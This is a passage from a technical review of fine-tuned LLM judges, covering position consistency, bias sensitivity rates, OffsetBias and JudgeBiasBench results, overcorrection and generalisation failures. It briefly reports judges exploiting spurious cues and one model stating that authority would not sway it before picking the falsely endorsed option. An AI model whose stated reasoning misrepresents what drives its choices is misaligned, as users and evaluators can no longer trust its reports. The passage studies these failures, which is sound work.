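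The figure for agreement between modes also needs caution because it comes from FairJudge's own benchmark. The benchmark's roughly 1,000 cases come from the same processed records as the training data. No case appears in both, but the two share rubrics and a style of labelling. People checked the benchmark's structure and looked for leaks, but they did not relabel the verdicts. A judge can therefore raise its score by learning patterns specific to the pipeline. The scores of other models may reflect this. JudgeLM-7B, a 2023 judge trained on the same original records, scored 69.6%, ahead of the much larger and newer Qwen2.5-72B at 67.5%. The JudgeLM test set has a similar connection to the training data, so the PandaLM result is the best evidence in the table.

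### When consistency rises without accuracy

J1's stricter reward is not the only case in which a more consistent judge was no more accurate. JudgeLM's results contain another. Zhu and colleagues report judges that trained on 100,000 examples without any of the three augmentations, and judges that used all of them. These are the results in percent on the test set without reference answers:

| Size | Agreement, plain | Agreement, full recipe | Consistency, plain | Consistency, full recipe |
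|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 83.7 | 81.1 | 82.6 | 83.6 |
| 13B | 85.9 | 84.3 | 83.0 | 85.0 |
| 33B | 90.1 | 89.0 | 87.9 | 91.4 |

At every size, the full recipe made the judge more consistent but less accurate, so someone who looked only at consistency would have called the change an improvement. The swapped copies may not have caused the drop in accuracy, because part of the full recipe's training teaches the judge to use references, a skill this test doesn't measure.

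The gap between the two can be very large when consistency only means repeating a score. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two untuned models score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so on 92.3%. Their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.28 and 0.34, while the human raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.97 on average. Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average. All the answers came from GPT-2, a very small, old model, so the correlations may differ for better answers.

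Labelled pairs in both orders are enough to detect the problem, as long as the count separates pairs that are right twice from pairs that are wrong twice. When training makes more verdicts consistent, the useful figure is the share of the net gain that is correct:

gain in right twice / (gain in right twice + gain in wrong twice)

If this figure is above one half, order-averaged accuracy has gone up. It was 74% for the invented judge with 200 pairs. For J1, switching from the ordinary reward to the stricter one gives about 45%, so its accuracy fell slightly. The labels should come from people or from checkable answers. If they come from the teacher that supplied the training data, a judge that has learned the teacher's consistent errors will get credit for them.

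It also helps to track the pairs that the base model got wrong in both orders, 20 of them in the invented example. A swap test does not catch these errors, and training the model on its own verdicts that survive the test would teach it to repeat them. If the fine-tuned judge now gets many of these pairs right, it has learned more than to ignore the order. A few will change by chance, so the count has to be compared with the number of pairs that went from right in both orders to wrong in both.

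## Training against length, style and other biases

Swapping the order of two answers can't detect a judge that always picks the longer one, because its verdict stays the same in both orders. To find preferences like this, researchers change a feature that should not matter, such as length or tone, and check whether the verdict changes.

A wrong verdict alone is not evidence of bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* illustrates this with a question about the square root of 36. One answer gives 6 and the other gives 7, in much the same style. A judge that picks 7 has made an error, because it could not tell which answer was right. If a judge picks 6 but switches to 7 once the wrong answer cites an impressive source, it has a bias. In the paper's notation, slightly simplified,

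verdict = f(Q, Z, C)

where Q is the quality of the answers, Z is their irrelevant features and C is the surrounding context, such as a note about what other people prefer. A bias is a systematic change in the verdict when Z or C changes and Q does not.

The bias sensitivity rate (BSR) counts such changes among the pairs that the judge originally got right:

BSR = (pairs right before the change and wrong after it) / (pairs right before the change)

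Suppose a judge is right on 150 of 200 pairs. Someone then rewrites the worse answers in a more confident tone, and 30 of the 150 verdicts become wrong. The BSR is 30/150, or 20%. If 10 of the other 50 verdicts become right, accuracy falls from 75% to 65%.

The BSR counts only verdicts that started out correct, which excludes many plain errors but not noise. A judge that picks verdicts at random has a BSR of about 50%, although no feature sways it. Noise changes about as many verdicts from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so it barely affects accuracy, while a bias changes more of them in one direction. The drop in accuracy is therefore worth reporting alongside the BSR.

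### OffsetBias and its attractive wrong answers

The usual way to train a judge against a bias is to add pairs in which the worse answer has the feature the judge tends to favor. In ordinary preference data, the better answer often has that feature. Park and colleagues point out that GPT-4 wrote most of the preferred answers in many judges' training sets, so a judge could learn to favor GPT-4's long, detailed style. In their OffsetBias dataset, GPT-4 wrote most of the bad answers instead.

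They first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers that showed a particular bias, but it struggled to make them difficult enough. Asking for errors worked better, since GPT-4's answers were already polished. They used two methods:

- **Off-topic answers.** As in the Self-Taught Evaluator's training pairs, the bad answer belongs to a similar but different question. GPT-4 writes both, while the good answer comes from a weaker model or an existing dataset.
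- **Erroneous answers.** GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus writes an answer that looks right but has a flaw, such as a false fact or a missing part. One example is a good description of the kookaburra, except that it makes the bird a native of Korea.

Park and colleagues then dropped the pairs that were too easy, which were those that both GPT-3.5 and a judge trained on ordinary data got right. Dropping these and removing badly made answers cut about 60% of the pairs and left 8,504. The remaining pairs were added to 268,000 ordinary examples and made up about 3% of the training data.

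To test the result, they collected 80 pairs with six kinds of misleading answer and judged each pair in both orders. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| What the worse answer does | Trials | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | After ordinary data | With OffsetBias added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is much longer | 34 | 23.5 | 76.5 | 85.3 |
| Gives more concrete details | 28 | 53.6 | 92.9 | 100.0 |
| Discusses a text the user forgot to include | 26 | 61.5 | 34.6 | 92.3 |
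| Continues the user's text instead of following the instruction | 24 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 95.8 |
| Obeys a request inside the user's text | 24 | 41.7 | 29.2 | 50.0 |
| Gives familiar facts instead of what was asked | 24 | 58.3 | 75.0 | 83.3 |
| All six | 160 | 51.2 | 66.3 | 85.0 |

Ordinary preference data produced most of the improvement on length but made the judge worse on two of the other patterns, though neither was tested in enough trials to be certain. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* classes the last of the six patterns as an error rather than a bias, because the judge may have misunderstood the question.

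The gain was smaller on ordinary answers. Agreement with human votes on MT-Bench rose from 73.7% with ordinary data to 77.9% with OffsetBias. On the part of LLMBar whose wrong answers were made by the same off-topic method as some of the training pairs, accuracy rose from 73.4% to 91.8%. Leaving the off-topic pairs out of training lowered the overall LLMBar score by 14 points but barely changed the scores on two other tests. Leaving out the erroneous answers lowered the scores on all three by three to five points.

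Park and colleagues warn that a collection of counter-examples "naturally introduces a bias in the opposite direction" and recommend OffsetBias only as a supplement to other data.

### The twelve biases of JudgeBiasBench

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* introduces a larger test, JudgeBiasBench, and a training method. The test starts with 500 human-labelled pairs for each of 12 biases. The last column shows how often each change made the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct switch from a correct verdict to a wrong one.

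| Bias | What changes | Pairs kept | BSR, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | The worse answer becomes longer | 291 | 36.2 |
| Authority | The worse answer cites sources | 380 | 20.9 |
| Beauty | The worse answer gets attractive formatting | 304 | 42.2 |
| Assertiveness | The worse answer sounds certain | 351 | 23.3 |
| Sycophancy | The worse answer flatters or agrees with the user | 295 | 27.6 |
| Sentiment | The worse answer gets an emotional tone | 397 | 12.3 |
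| Concreteness | The worse answer gets more figures and technical terms | 362 | 15.9 |
| Bandwagon | A note claims that most people prefer the worse answer | 500 | 31.0 |
| Superficial reflection | "Wait, let me think" or similar words stand between the better answer and the worse one | 500 | 33.7 |
| Position | The worse answer moves to the first slot | 500 | 30.0 |
| Gender | The better answer opens by stating the writer's gender | 327 | 22.0 |
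| Race | The better answer opens by stating the writer's race | 297 | 28.8 |

For the first seven biases, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrites both answers, adding the feature to the worse one and weakening it in the better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judges the new pair, which is kept only if the verdict still matches the human label. The identity statements go through the same check. Two PhD students reviewed 100 of the rewritten pairs that passed and found that the feature was present in 95 and that the better answer was still better in 97.

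The training pairs come from a different set of preference data. For the style and identity biases, the better answer stays unchanged, and GPT-4o writes a new worse answer with a subtle mistake and a prominent feature. For the other three biases, a program changes the context or the order, as in the test. GPT-4o then checks that the better answer is still better, which removed 11.9% of the pairs. In one removed pair, the user had written "I want to argue with you", and the formatted "worse" answer was a useful guide to debating.

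The researchers repeated the check with Qwen3-235B to see whether GPT-4o was too lenient in checking its own output. The two models agreed on 83.7% of the pairs, but two checkers that each discarded 12% at random would agree on 79%, so this is weaker support than it seems. The students' review is more reassuring, because they found the better answer still better in 96 of 100 training pairs, though the intended feature was present in only 87.

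The model first learns to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning on 100 examples of each bias. It then trains with GRPO, with a reward of 1 point for a correct verdict and a half-point penalty for badly formatted output. The main recipe uses one targeted pair for every four ordinary ones.

### Before and after for Qwen2.5-7B

The researchers trained several versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The last four rows show general benchmarks, where a judge must choose correctly with the two answers shown in both orders. RMB and RM-Bench are two further collections of preference pairs. All figures are percentages.

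| Measure | No training | SFT only | SFT and GRPO, ordinary pairs | SFT and GRPO, targeted pairs included | SFT with OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unaltered pairs | 71.8 | 72.8 | 73.1 | 72.1 | 74.8 |
| Accuracy, altered pairs | 61.4 | 60.8 | 64.9 | 77.4 | 66.9 |
| BSR | 26.9 | 26.4 | 20.7 | 10.8 | 20.5 |
| RewardBench | 68.3 | 68.8 | 80.4 | 79.7 | 77.4 |
| *JudgeBench* | 37.1 | 41.4 | 53.4 | 49.7 | 51.4 |
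| RMB | 59.3 | 62.3 | 61.6 | 60.7 | 62.5 |
| RM-Bench | 45.8 | 49.9 | 61.8 | 59.3 | 62.9 |

Supervised fine-tuning alone left the BSR almost unchanged. Adding GRPO on ordinary pairs lowered it to 20.7%, and including targeted pairs lowered it further, to 10.8%. Part of the drop to 20.7% may reflect steadier judging rather than less bias, because the accuracy lost to the added features fell only from 10.4 to 8.2 points.

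Training hardly changed accuracy on unaltered pairs, but the untrained model's accuracy may be inflated. The better answer comes first in the position and reflection tests, which make up about 1,000 of the 4,504 unaltered pairs. The untrained Qwen was right on 87% of these and 68% of the rest, so a preference for the first answer probably raised its score. If training weakened that preference, the model's judgement on the other pairs could have improved even though its overall accuracy hardly changed.

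The targeted judge beat the untrained model on all four general benchmarks but scored 0.7 to 3.7 points below the judge trained on ordinary pairs. Raising the share of targeted pairs to half lowered its scores further, to 53.2% on RMB and 56.5% on RM-Bench, and did not improve the BSR, which was 11.9%.

OffsetBias did about as well on BSR as GRPO with ordinary pairs, but the OffsetBias version had only supervised fine-tuning, so the result doesn't cleanly compare the datasets. Reward models allow a cleaner comparison because they were trained with the same loss function. Adding targeted pairs cut a Qwen reward model's BSR from 33.3% to 14.4% and hardly changed its scores on the general benchmarks.

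### Other fine-tuned judges and their base models

The benchmark also includes Selene Mini, a judge from the company Atla, and the model it came from, Llama 3.1 8B. The results in percent are:

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Selene Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unaltered pairs | 71.2 | 75.2 |
| Accuracy, altered pairs | 56.9 | 60.8 |
| BSR | 31.6 | 23.9 |
| RewardBench | 62.2 | 80.2 |
| *JudgeBench* | 30.3 | 24.9 |
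| RMB | 57.0 | 60.6 |
| RM-Bench | 50.8 | 58.0 |

Selene Mini was more accurate than Llama on most tests and had a lower BSR, but on the hard questions of *JudgeBench* it judged only 87 of 350 pairs correctly in both orders, compared with 106 for Llama.

The fall in BSR is also less impressive than it looks, because the added features lowered both models' accuracy by about 14 points. For Selene Mini, 816 verdicts went from right to wrong and 168 from wrong to right. For Llama, the published percentages imply roughly 1,010 and 370. Selene Mini changed its verdict less often, but its net shift towards the worse answer was nearly the same as Llama's, at about 650 pairs.

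Three older fine-tuned judges did badly on JudgeBiasBench. JudgeLM-7B had a BSR of 31.6%, Auto-J 38.5% and Prometheus 2 7B 42.4%, compared with 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 12.3% for o4-mini, which were only prompted. The JudgeBiasBench paper suggests that current fine-tuning may encourage judges to rely on superficial features.

This comparison cannot show that fine-tuning caused the bias. The older judges were fine-tuned from Vicuna, Llama-2-Chat and Mistral, and the benchmark has no results for those models, which may have been just as easy to sway before judge training. GPT-3.5, a prompted model from the same period, had a BSR of 35.2%. JudgeLM was also right on only 53.4% of the unaltered pairs, so many of its changed verdicts may be noise. For Qwen and Llama, the only two base models the paper tests, the BSR fell after judge training.

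In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) found a case where ordinary preference training made models worse judges. They trained two chat models with DPO on UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset. The error rate when judging RewardBench rose from 14.3% to 20.6% for Mistral 7B and from 21.5% to 23.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. When the training data included answers that a teacher model had rewritten to add misleading features, the rates were 13.3% and 20.3%. The models seem to have been trained on answers rather than judgements, as in Together AI's experiment, so the result may not apply to ordinary judge training.

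### Biases that nobody listed

The features in that experiment came from an automatic search for new biases. A teacher model adds a known misleading feature to the worse answers, and the judge generates explanations for the verdicts it gets wrong. The teacher uses these explanations to propose further biases. The search keeps a proposed bias if adding the corresponding feature to the worse answers raises the judge's error rate on *JudgeBench*. Lai and colleagues found 27 biases in Qwen2.5-7B and 29 in Llama 3.1 8B, including a preference for novel information and one for wording that exactly matches a source.

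Those counts are probably too high, because any rise in the error rate is counted and a harmless change has roughly an even chance of causing one. Length may also explain much of the effect. In a separate check on RewardBench, the added features raised a Llama model's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but only to 27.9% after the researchers cut the altered answers back to their original length, though cutting may have removed some of the other features too. Still, a list of 12 is unlikely to be complete.

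Training on some biases may not help with others. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Yang and colleagues' bias detector, a second model that checks a judge's work, on three biases missing from its training: invented citations, confident wording and professional formatting. Accuracy was lower with the detector in five of the nine combinations of judge and bias, by at most 2.6 points, but the detector helped all three judges with invented citations.

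A sentence warning the judge about the bias was often more effective. It raised the accuracy of Gemma 4 26B on pairs with invented citations from 51.0% to 74.8%, so such a warning is a useful baseline to try before training a judge. However, the citations were always on the wrong answer, so a judge that marked down every answer with citations would do very well on this test.

### Has the judge learned to vote against the feature?

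The same question arises for the Qwen judge with targeted training, which was right on 77.4% of the altered pairs and 72.1% of the unaltered ones. If it ignored the added features, the two figures should be about equal. The published percentages imply that the changes turned about 350 of its correct verdicts wrong and about 590 wrong ones right. A dozen other versions trained on targeted pairs, either with GRPO or as reward models, also did better on altered pairs, by 0.2 to 8.9 points. All the versions trained without targeted pairs did worse on altered pairs than on unaltered ones.

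*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* does not discuss this reversal, but the training data may explain it. In the targeted pairs for style biases, the worse answer always has the prominent feature. A judge can therefore earn rewards by voting against citations or confident wording without checking the content. The worse answer also has the feature in the style tests, so a judge with this habit would appear robust on them.

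Other explanations are possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed altered pairs in which the better answer no longer looked better, so the remaining pairs may be easier than the originals. A new preference for the second slot could also raise the Qwen judge's score on the position test, which moves the better answer there. Slot preference cannot explain the gaps of up to 6.5 points in the reward models, because they score each answer alone.

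The identity biases offer a partial check on whether a judge learned to reject every answer with an identity statement. These statements were on the worse answers in training but are on the better ones in the test, so a judge that always rejected such answers would fail. The Llama reward model had an overall BSR of 9.3%, and identity pairs made up 21% of its test. Even if all its changes from right to wrong were on those pairs, its BSR on them would be about 45%, so it doesn't reject every such answer, though it may have a milder preference against them.

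A direct test would put each feature on the better answer as well as on the worse one. The following accuracies are invented:

| Judge | No added feature | Feature on the worse answer | Feature on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the feature | 72% | 60% | 82% |
| Ignores the feature | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Votes against the feature | 72% | 77% | 66% |

The usual test gives only the first two columns of figures, in which the third judge looks best. Subtracting the accuracy with the feature on the worse answer from the accuracy with it on the better answer gives +22, 0 and −11 points. The difference is positive if the judge favors the feature and negative if the judge penalizes it. Calculating this difference for both the base model and the fine-tuned judge would show whether training removed the preference or reversed it.

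### Evidence of overcorrection

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, ran such a test on questions with one right and one wrong option. They added claims such as "90% of people choose" one of the two, and measured how often Qwen3-4B kept the answer it had given without the claim. They trained one version only on claims that supported the wrong option. The share of unchanged answers rose from 63.6% to 84.2% when the crowd was wrong, but fell from 90.4% to 71.2% when it was right. This measure counts changes in either direction, but the researchers conclude that the model had learned to reject the crowd.

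Another version trained on claims that were right half the time, so that the crowd's opinion did not predict the answer. When the crowd was wrong, the model kept 80.0% of its answers, and its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 83.3%. When the crowd was right, it kept 89.7%, and its accuracy rose from 83.8% to 91.9%. The reward also included a bonus for resisting a wrong crowd and penalties for following a wrong crowd or rejecting a right one. With balanced data but without these reward terms, the model kept only 65.8% of its answers against a wrong crowd, close to the untrained figure.

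Wang and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on examples of independent reasoning. In a sample of 50 written reasons from that model, 89% contained phrases about thinking independently, but only 12% used relevant knowledge. In one case the model wrote that authority would not sway it, then picked the option with the false expert endorsement. A judge's written statement that it will ignore a feature is therefore poor evidence that the feature has no effect on its choice.

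Training a judge to ignore a feature completely may be a mistake when people have some reason to like that feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the feature always lost, then compared the models' choices with those of human raters on 100 pairs per feature. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vague answers, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. They attribute the two rises to overcorrection, since before this training the models had liked lists about as much as people did, and flattery less. These rises are only four or five pairs in 100, so they are weak evidence.

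The right correction also depends on the direction of the judge's original bias. In the 2026 paper *Judging the Judges*, three models preferred longer versions of an answer, but Claude slightly preferred more concise ones. Training every judge to treat the longer answer as worse would make a judge like Claude more biased.

A judge can also overcorrect by calling too many ties, as Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) found in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* when they changed only the prompt. In one test, both answers reached the right conclusion, but the one with citations left out part of the reasoning. On 91 of 100 such pairs, two people agreed that the answer without citations was better. Stricter instructions to ignore citations stopped citations from leading judges to the worse answer, but also turned some correct choices into ties. Accuracy stayed at 93% or higher when one answer was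 plainly wrong, so a test with only clear mistakes would have missed the loss. Removing the citations first and then judging recovered nearly all of the correct choices.

Training data can teach a judge to ignore a feature without teaching it to call everything a tie. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) added two kinds of answer pairs to the training data for reward models. In the first kind, the answers differ in a real quality such as factual accuracy, and the better one is labeled the winner. In the second, two answers are placed under an unrelated question and labeled a tie, because neither helps and length or style is no reason to prefer one. This raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%. If a judge cannot call ties, the training data can instead include the feature equally often in better and worse answers, as in the experiment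 with crowds.

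## Where fine-tuned judges do worse

The test set published with a fine-tuned judge usually resembles its training set, with the same prompt, similar questions and labels from the same source. A judge can therefore do well on it by learning a pattern that may not hold on other data. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) has an extreme example from a related task, in which a judge reads the record of an AI agent's failed attempt and names the step where it went wrong. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on held-out records from 51.4% to nearly 100%, but the tuned model had learned to rely on where the written reasoning in the record stopped. The held-out records had the same cue as the training records, so testing on them could not reveal this. When the researchers changed where the reasoning stopped, the tuned model often named a step after the real error, while the untuned model lost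 only 4.5 points.

### Four early judges outside their own tests

Huang and colleagues state this problem most strongly in their 2024 study, which ran the released versions of JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus on each other's test sets. On three of the sets, the judge chooses between two answers, and the table shows how often its choice agrees with the label, in percent. On the Prometheus set, the judge gives a score, and the table shows the correlation with GPT-4's scores.

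| Judge | JudgeLM set | PandaLM set | Auto-J set | Prometheus set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.61 |
| Prometheus 13B, asked to choose | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | – |
| Prometheus 13B, scoring each answer | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 0.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |

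The worst failures came when the format changed. Prometheus was trained only to score single answers, and when asked to choose between two, it did worse on the first two sets than a random pick among three verdicts. When it scored each answer separately and a program compared the scores, its accuracy on the JudgeLM set more than doubled, and on the Auto-J set it overtook GPT-3.5. So Prometheus could often identify the better answer when it used the format it was trained on.

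Within one format, the judges transferred better than the study's conclusion suggests. Auto-J beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test set. Auto-J, which had trained on both formats, also scored single answers almost as well as GPT-3.5. Conversations with several turns were harder. All four judges had trained on single questions, and they reached 48.7% to 55.2% on the multi-turn part of MT-Bench, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4.

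The judges also preferred polished wrong answers. On LLMBar's ordinary pairs, the four judges were right 53% to 70% of the time. On its four adversarial sets, where the wrong answer looks better, they scored between 16.5% and 46.8%, while GPT-4 scored between 64.2% and 76.6%. Random guessing would score 50%, so most of the four judges' scores suggest a preference for the better-looking answer. Some of the shortfall may come from ties, which always count as wrong on LLMBar.

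Huang and colleagues tested whether Auto-J and Prometheus followed changed instructions by asking them to judge one quality at a time, such as invented facts, toxic language or safety. They ran each judge with an instruction about that quality and again with the usual general prompt. In eight of nine comparisons, the specific instruction lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 4.1 points. Huang and colleagues conclude that both judges had lost the ability to understand instructions. But in the ninth comparison, the specific instruction raised Auto-J's accuracy on safety from 71.8% to 86.9%. Only that comparison required choosing between two answers, which was most of what Auto-J had trained on. Auto-J may therefore have followed new instructions in its familiar format and ignored them elsewhere.

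A sharper check uses pairs of answers on which two criteria disagree, such as a correct but rude answer and a polite but wrong one. A judge that follows its instructions should change its verdict when the criterion changes from accuracy to courtesy. A judge that always picks the same answer under both criteria is not following its instructions, even if its accuracy is high.

Changing the prompt did not help the fine-tuned judges either. When asked to explain before deciding, JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their old output format and wrote no reasoning first. The same request raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.7 and 5.6 points on two test sets. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy from 82.4% to 68.6% on its own test set and from 68.2% to 41.1% on PandaLM's. This second result is weaker evidence about the effect of fine-tuning, because worked examples also cut GPT-4's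 accuracy on PandaLM's set from 75.8% to 64.9%.

The explanations were likely missing because the judges had learned to put the verdict first. *InstructReplay* (2026) describes a similar effect in models that learned facts from 9,600 short question–answer pairs. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the original models' answers to general requests averaged about 340. After training, a program could not read 45% of the answers on a reasoning benchmark, up from 6% before. Models whose answers had shortened more tended to lose more accuracy. The loss of knowledge was far smaller when the researchers measured it from the probabilities of the answer options instead of from written answers. A simple way to look for this effect in a judge is to compare its output length with its base model's on requests that call for reasoning.

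### Is a fine-tuned judge only a classifier?

Huang and colleagues explained all of these failures by saying that fine-tuning turns a judge into a task-specific classifier. To support this, they trained three models on each judge's data:

- Vicuna-7B, writing its verdict as text.
- Vicuna-7B with a new output layer that can only pick a label or give a number.
- DeBERTa, a text classifier about a twentieth of Vicuna's size.

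The three models scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% on JudgeLM's test set, and 72.4%, 70.9% and 72.3% on PandaLM's. DeBERTa fell far behind only on Auto-J's set, perhaps because many of the inputs were too long for it. The three models also agreed with each other much more than they agreed with GPT-4.

These results show that a model can do well on such test sets without being able to write. They don't show that the writing version of Vicuna had lost anything, since models that learn from the same labels should agree. The description also combines two claims, that the judge works like a classifier and that it is overfitted to its training data. The second doesn't follow from the first, because a classifier can generalise well.

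Huang and colleagues later tested this more directly in *Think-J*. They trained the same chat models on the same preferences in several ways, then evaluated them on RewardBench, which was not the source of the training data. The classifier here is a scalar reward model, and HH-RLHF, like HelpSteer2, is a set of human preferences.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, HH-RLHF | Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | Qwen2.5-7B, HH-RLHF | Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 |
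|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 68.8 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| Imitation of bare verdicts | 72.2 | 54.6 | 77.0 | 83.5 |
| Imitation of written judgements | 72.2 | 74.8 | 79.7 | 79.8 |
| Classifier | 79.7 | 83.9 | 79.0 | 77.3 |
| Written judgements, DPO or GRPO | 81.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 85.3 |

The classifier built from Llama gained 11 and 15 points on this unfamiliar benchmark, so being a classifier doesn't make a judge narrow. The best judge that writes out its verdict led in all four columns, but by only 0.2 to 8.0 points, and it has a small advantage because its row reports the better of two methods.

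The table shows that Llama did clearly worse after imitating bare verdicts from HelpSteer2, falling from 68.8 to 54.6. Its score on ordinary chat fell only slightly, from 90.4 to 88.0, but its score on safety fell from 76.5 to 41.5 and on reasoning from 63.4 to 47.8. A developer who tested only chat would have missed the drop. The same recipe raised Qwen's score by six points, so imitating bare verdicts doesn't always lower scores, and the Llama run may simply have failed.

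The classifier description seems to fit judges that learn only verdicts better than those that learn to reason. Before the GRPO stage, some judges in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* learned to imitate verdicts alone, while others learned to imitate a teacher's reasons. Those that started with verdicts alone behaved more like direct classifiers and were easier to sway with misleading features.

### Missing baselines and later judges

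The result tables in the 2024 study include no untrained base models, so it is hard to tell what the four early judges lost in fine-tuning. Their falling short of GPT-4 shows that a 7-billion-parameter judge is weaker than a much larger model, which was probably true before training too. Before training, Vicuna-13B could not produce a pair of scores on most of JudgeLM's questions, so it had little judging ability in that format to lose.

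Later work with baselines confirms that fine-tuned judges do worse when the task format differs from the one they were trained on. In the Prometheus 2 experiments, Mixtral became about ten points less accurate at choosing the better of two answers after training only on scoring single answers. Merging in a copy trained on choosing more than made up for this loss, so it is avoidable.

The LLMBar result does not hold for newer judges. On RewardBench's Chat Hard category, which consists mostly of LLMBar pairs, JudgeLM 33B scores 51.0 and Prometheus 2 7B scores 49.2, while the OffsetBias judge scores 80.3. Base models also do poorly on this category, but with HelpSteer2 data, the best *Think-J* recipe raised Llama-3-8B from 44.7 to 74.3 and Qwen2.5-7B from 56.9 to 78.6. Fine-tuning can therefore either reduce a judge's preference for polished wrong answers or leave it in place.

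Fine-tuning also made most of the six specialised judges tested in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* more consistent, but the paper's measures use no labels and so cannot detect a loss of accuracy. Fine-tuned judges can still get worse on particular subjects. Selene Mini did worse than its base model on *JudgeBench*, and the mathematics judge trained by Su and colleagues became less accurate on safety.

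For users who want to keep a narrow judge, Huang and colleagues suggest sending its uncertain cases to a stronger model. They measure uncertainty by how widely the judge spreads its probability over possible next words, then subtract the same figure for the base model. On PandaLM's test set, JudgeLM was right on 79.8% of the half it was surest about, compared with 67.5% of a random half. Sending the other half to GPT-4 gave 75.1% accuracy overall, close to the 75.8% GPT-4 reached alone, with half as many GPT-4 calls. Subtracting the base model's figure made little difference on average, so the judge's own uncertainty may be enough.

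### Answers from newer models

The answers a judge grades change as new models appear, even if the format and instructions stay the same. Singh and colleagues' shelf-life study tested how well judges handle this change. Nine models each wrote 20 answers to every question in DeepScaleR, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems. The "weak" group, four mostly older models, solved 17% to 26% of the problems on a single try. The "strong" group, five mostly newer models, solved 42% to 50%.

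Each pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer by the same model, so a judge could not rely on differences in style between models. The weak and strong sets used the same questions. GPT-4o wrote judgements of the pairs, and the researchers sorted them by whether the verdict was correct. They trained three base models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO and a combination of the two.

The table gives consistent accuracy, in percent, on questions that were not in the training data.

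| Base model and training | Trained on weak, tested on weak | Trained on weak, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 30.8 | 27.8 | – |
| SFT | 46.1 | 41.9 | 42.2 |
| DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Ministral 8B, untrained | 33.8 | 29.1 | – |
| SFT | 45.9 | 41.9 | 43.9 |
| DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 59.2 |
| SFT and DPO | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.9 |
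| Mistral 24B, untrained | 40.8 | 38.0 | – |
| SFT | 47.5 | 46.6 | 47.7 |
| DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| SFT and DPO | 71.4 | 65.2 | 71.1 |

All nine judges trained on weak answers did worse on strong ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points, and Singh and colleagues conclude that such judges are not future-proof. But the untrained models also did worse, by 2.7 to 4.7 points, according to scores that appear only in the appendix. The average drop was 3.6 points for the trained judges and 3.5 for the untrained models. Much of the decline therefore probably comes from the answers, since a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, the trained judges dropped by 0.1 to 1.8 points and the untrained models by 1.3 to 1.4.

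To isolate the effect of training, one can subtract the base model's change from the judge's:

effect of training = (judge on new answers − judge on old answers) − (base on new answers − base on old answers)

This gives −3.5 points for Mistral 24B with SFT and DPO, and +3.1 for Ministral 8B with DPO. Each accuracy in the table has a margin of error of about two points, so single differences of this size could be due to chance. The comparison is also imperfect because the base models score not far above the 25% expected from random guessing, so they have less room to fall. Even on strong answers, every trained judge scored at least six points higher than its base model.

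Training on strong answers helped judges assess them, which is better evidence that old training data hurts performance. The gain was 0.3 to 2.0 points with SFT, 4.3 to 7.0 with DPO and 4.0 to 7.6 with both. On weak answers, these judges stayed close to the other judges, between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better. A judge retrained on newer answers can therefore usually replace the old one.

The researchers also gave DPO judges trained on weak answers one more pass of training on strong ones, which takes less compute than retraining from scratch. They conclude that this update removes much of the advantage of retraining, but the accuracies in the appendix are evidence against this. On strong answers, the update added 3.3 points for Llama, nothing for Ministral and 0.7 for Mistral, while retraining from scratch added 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4. The update did narrow the gap in accuracy between weak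 and strong answers, but for Ministral and Mistral this was mostly because accuracy on weak answers fell, so the smaller gap isn't an improvement for those two models.

The nine models that wrote the answers date from June 2024 to March 2025. A judge that stays in use after that will have to grade answers from much stronger models, and the study doesn't show how far its accuracy would fall.

### Questions the judge has not seen

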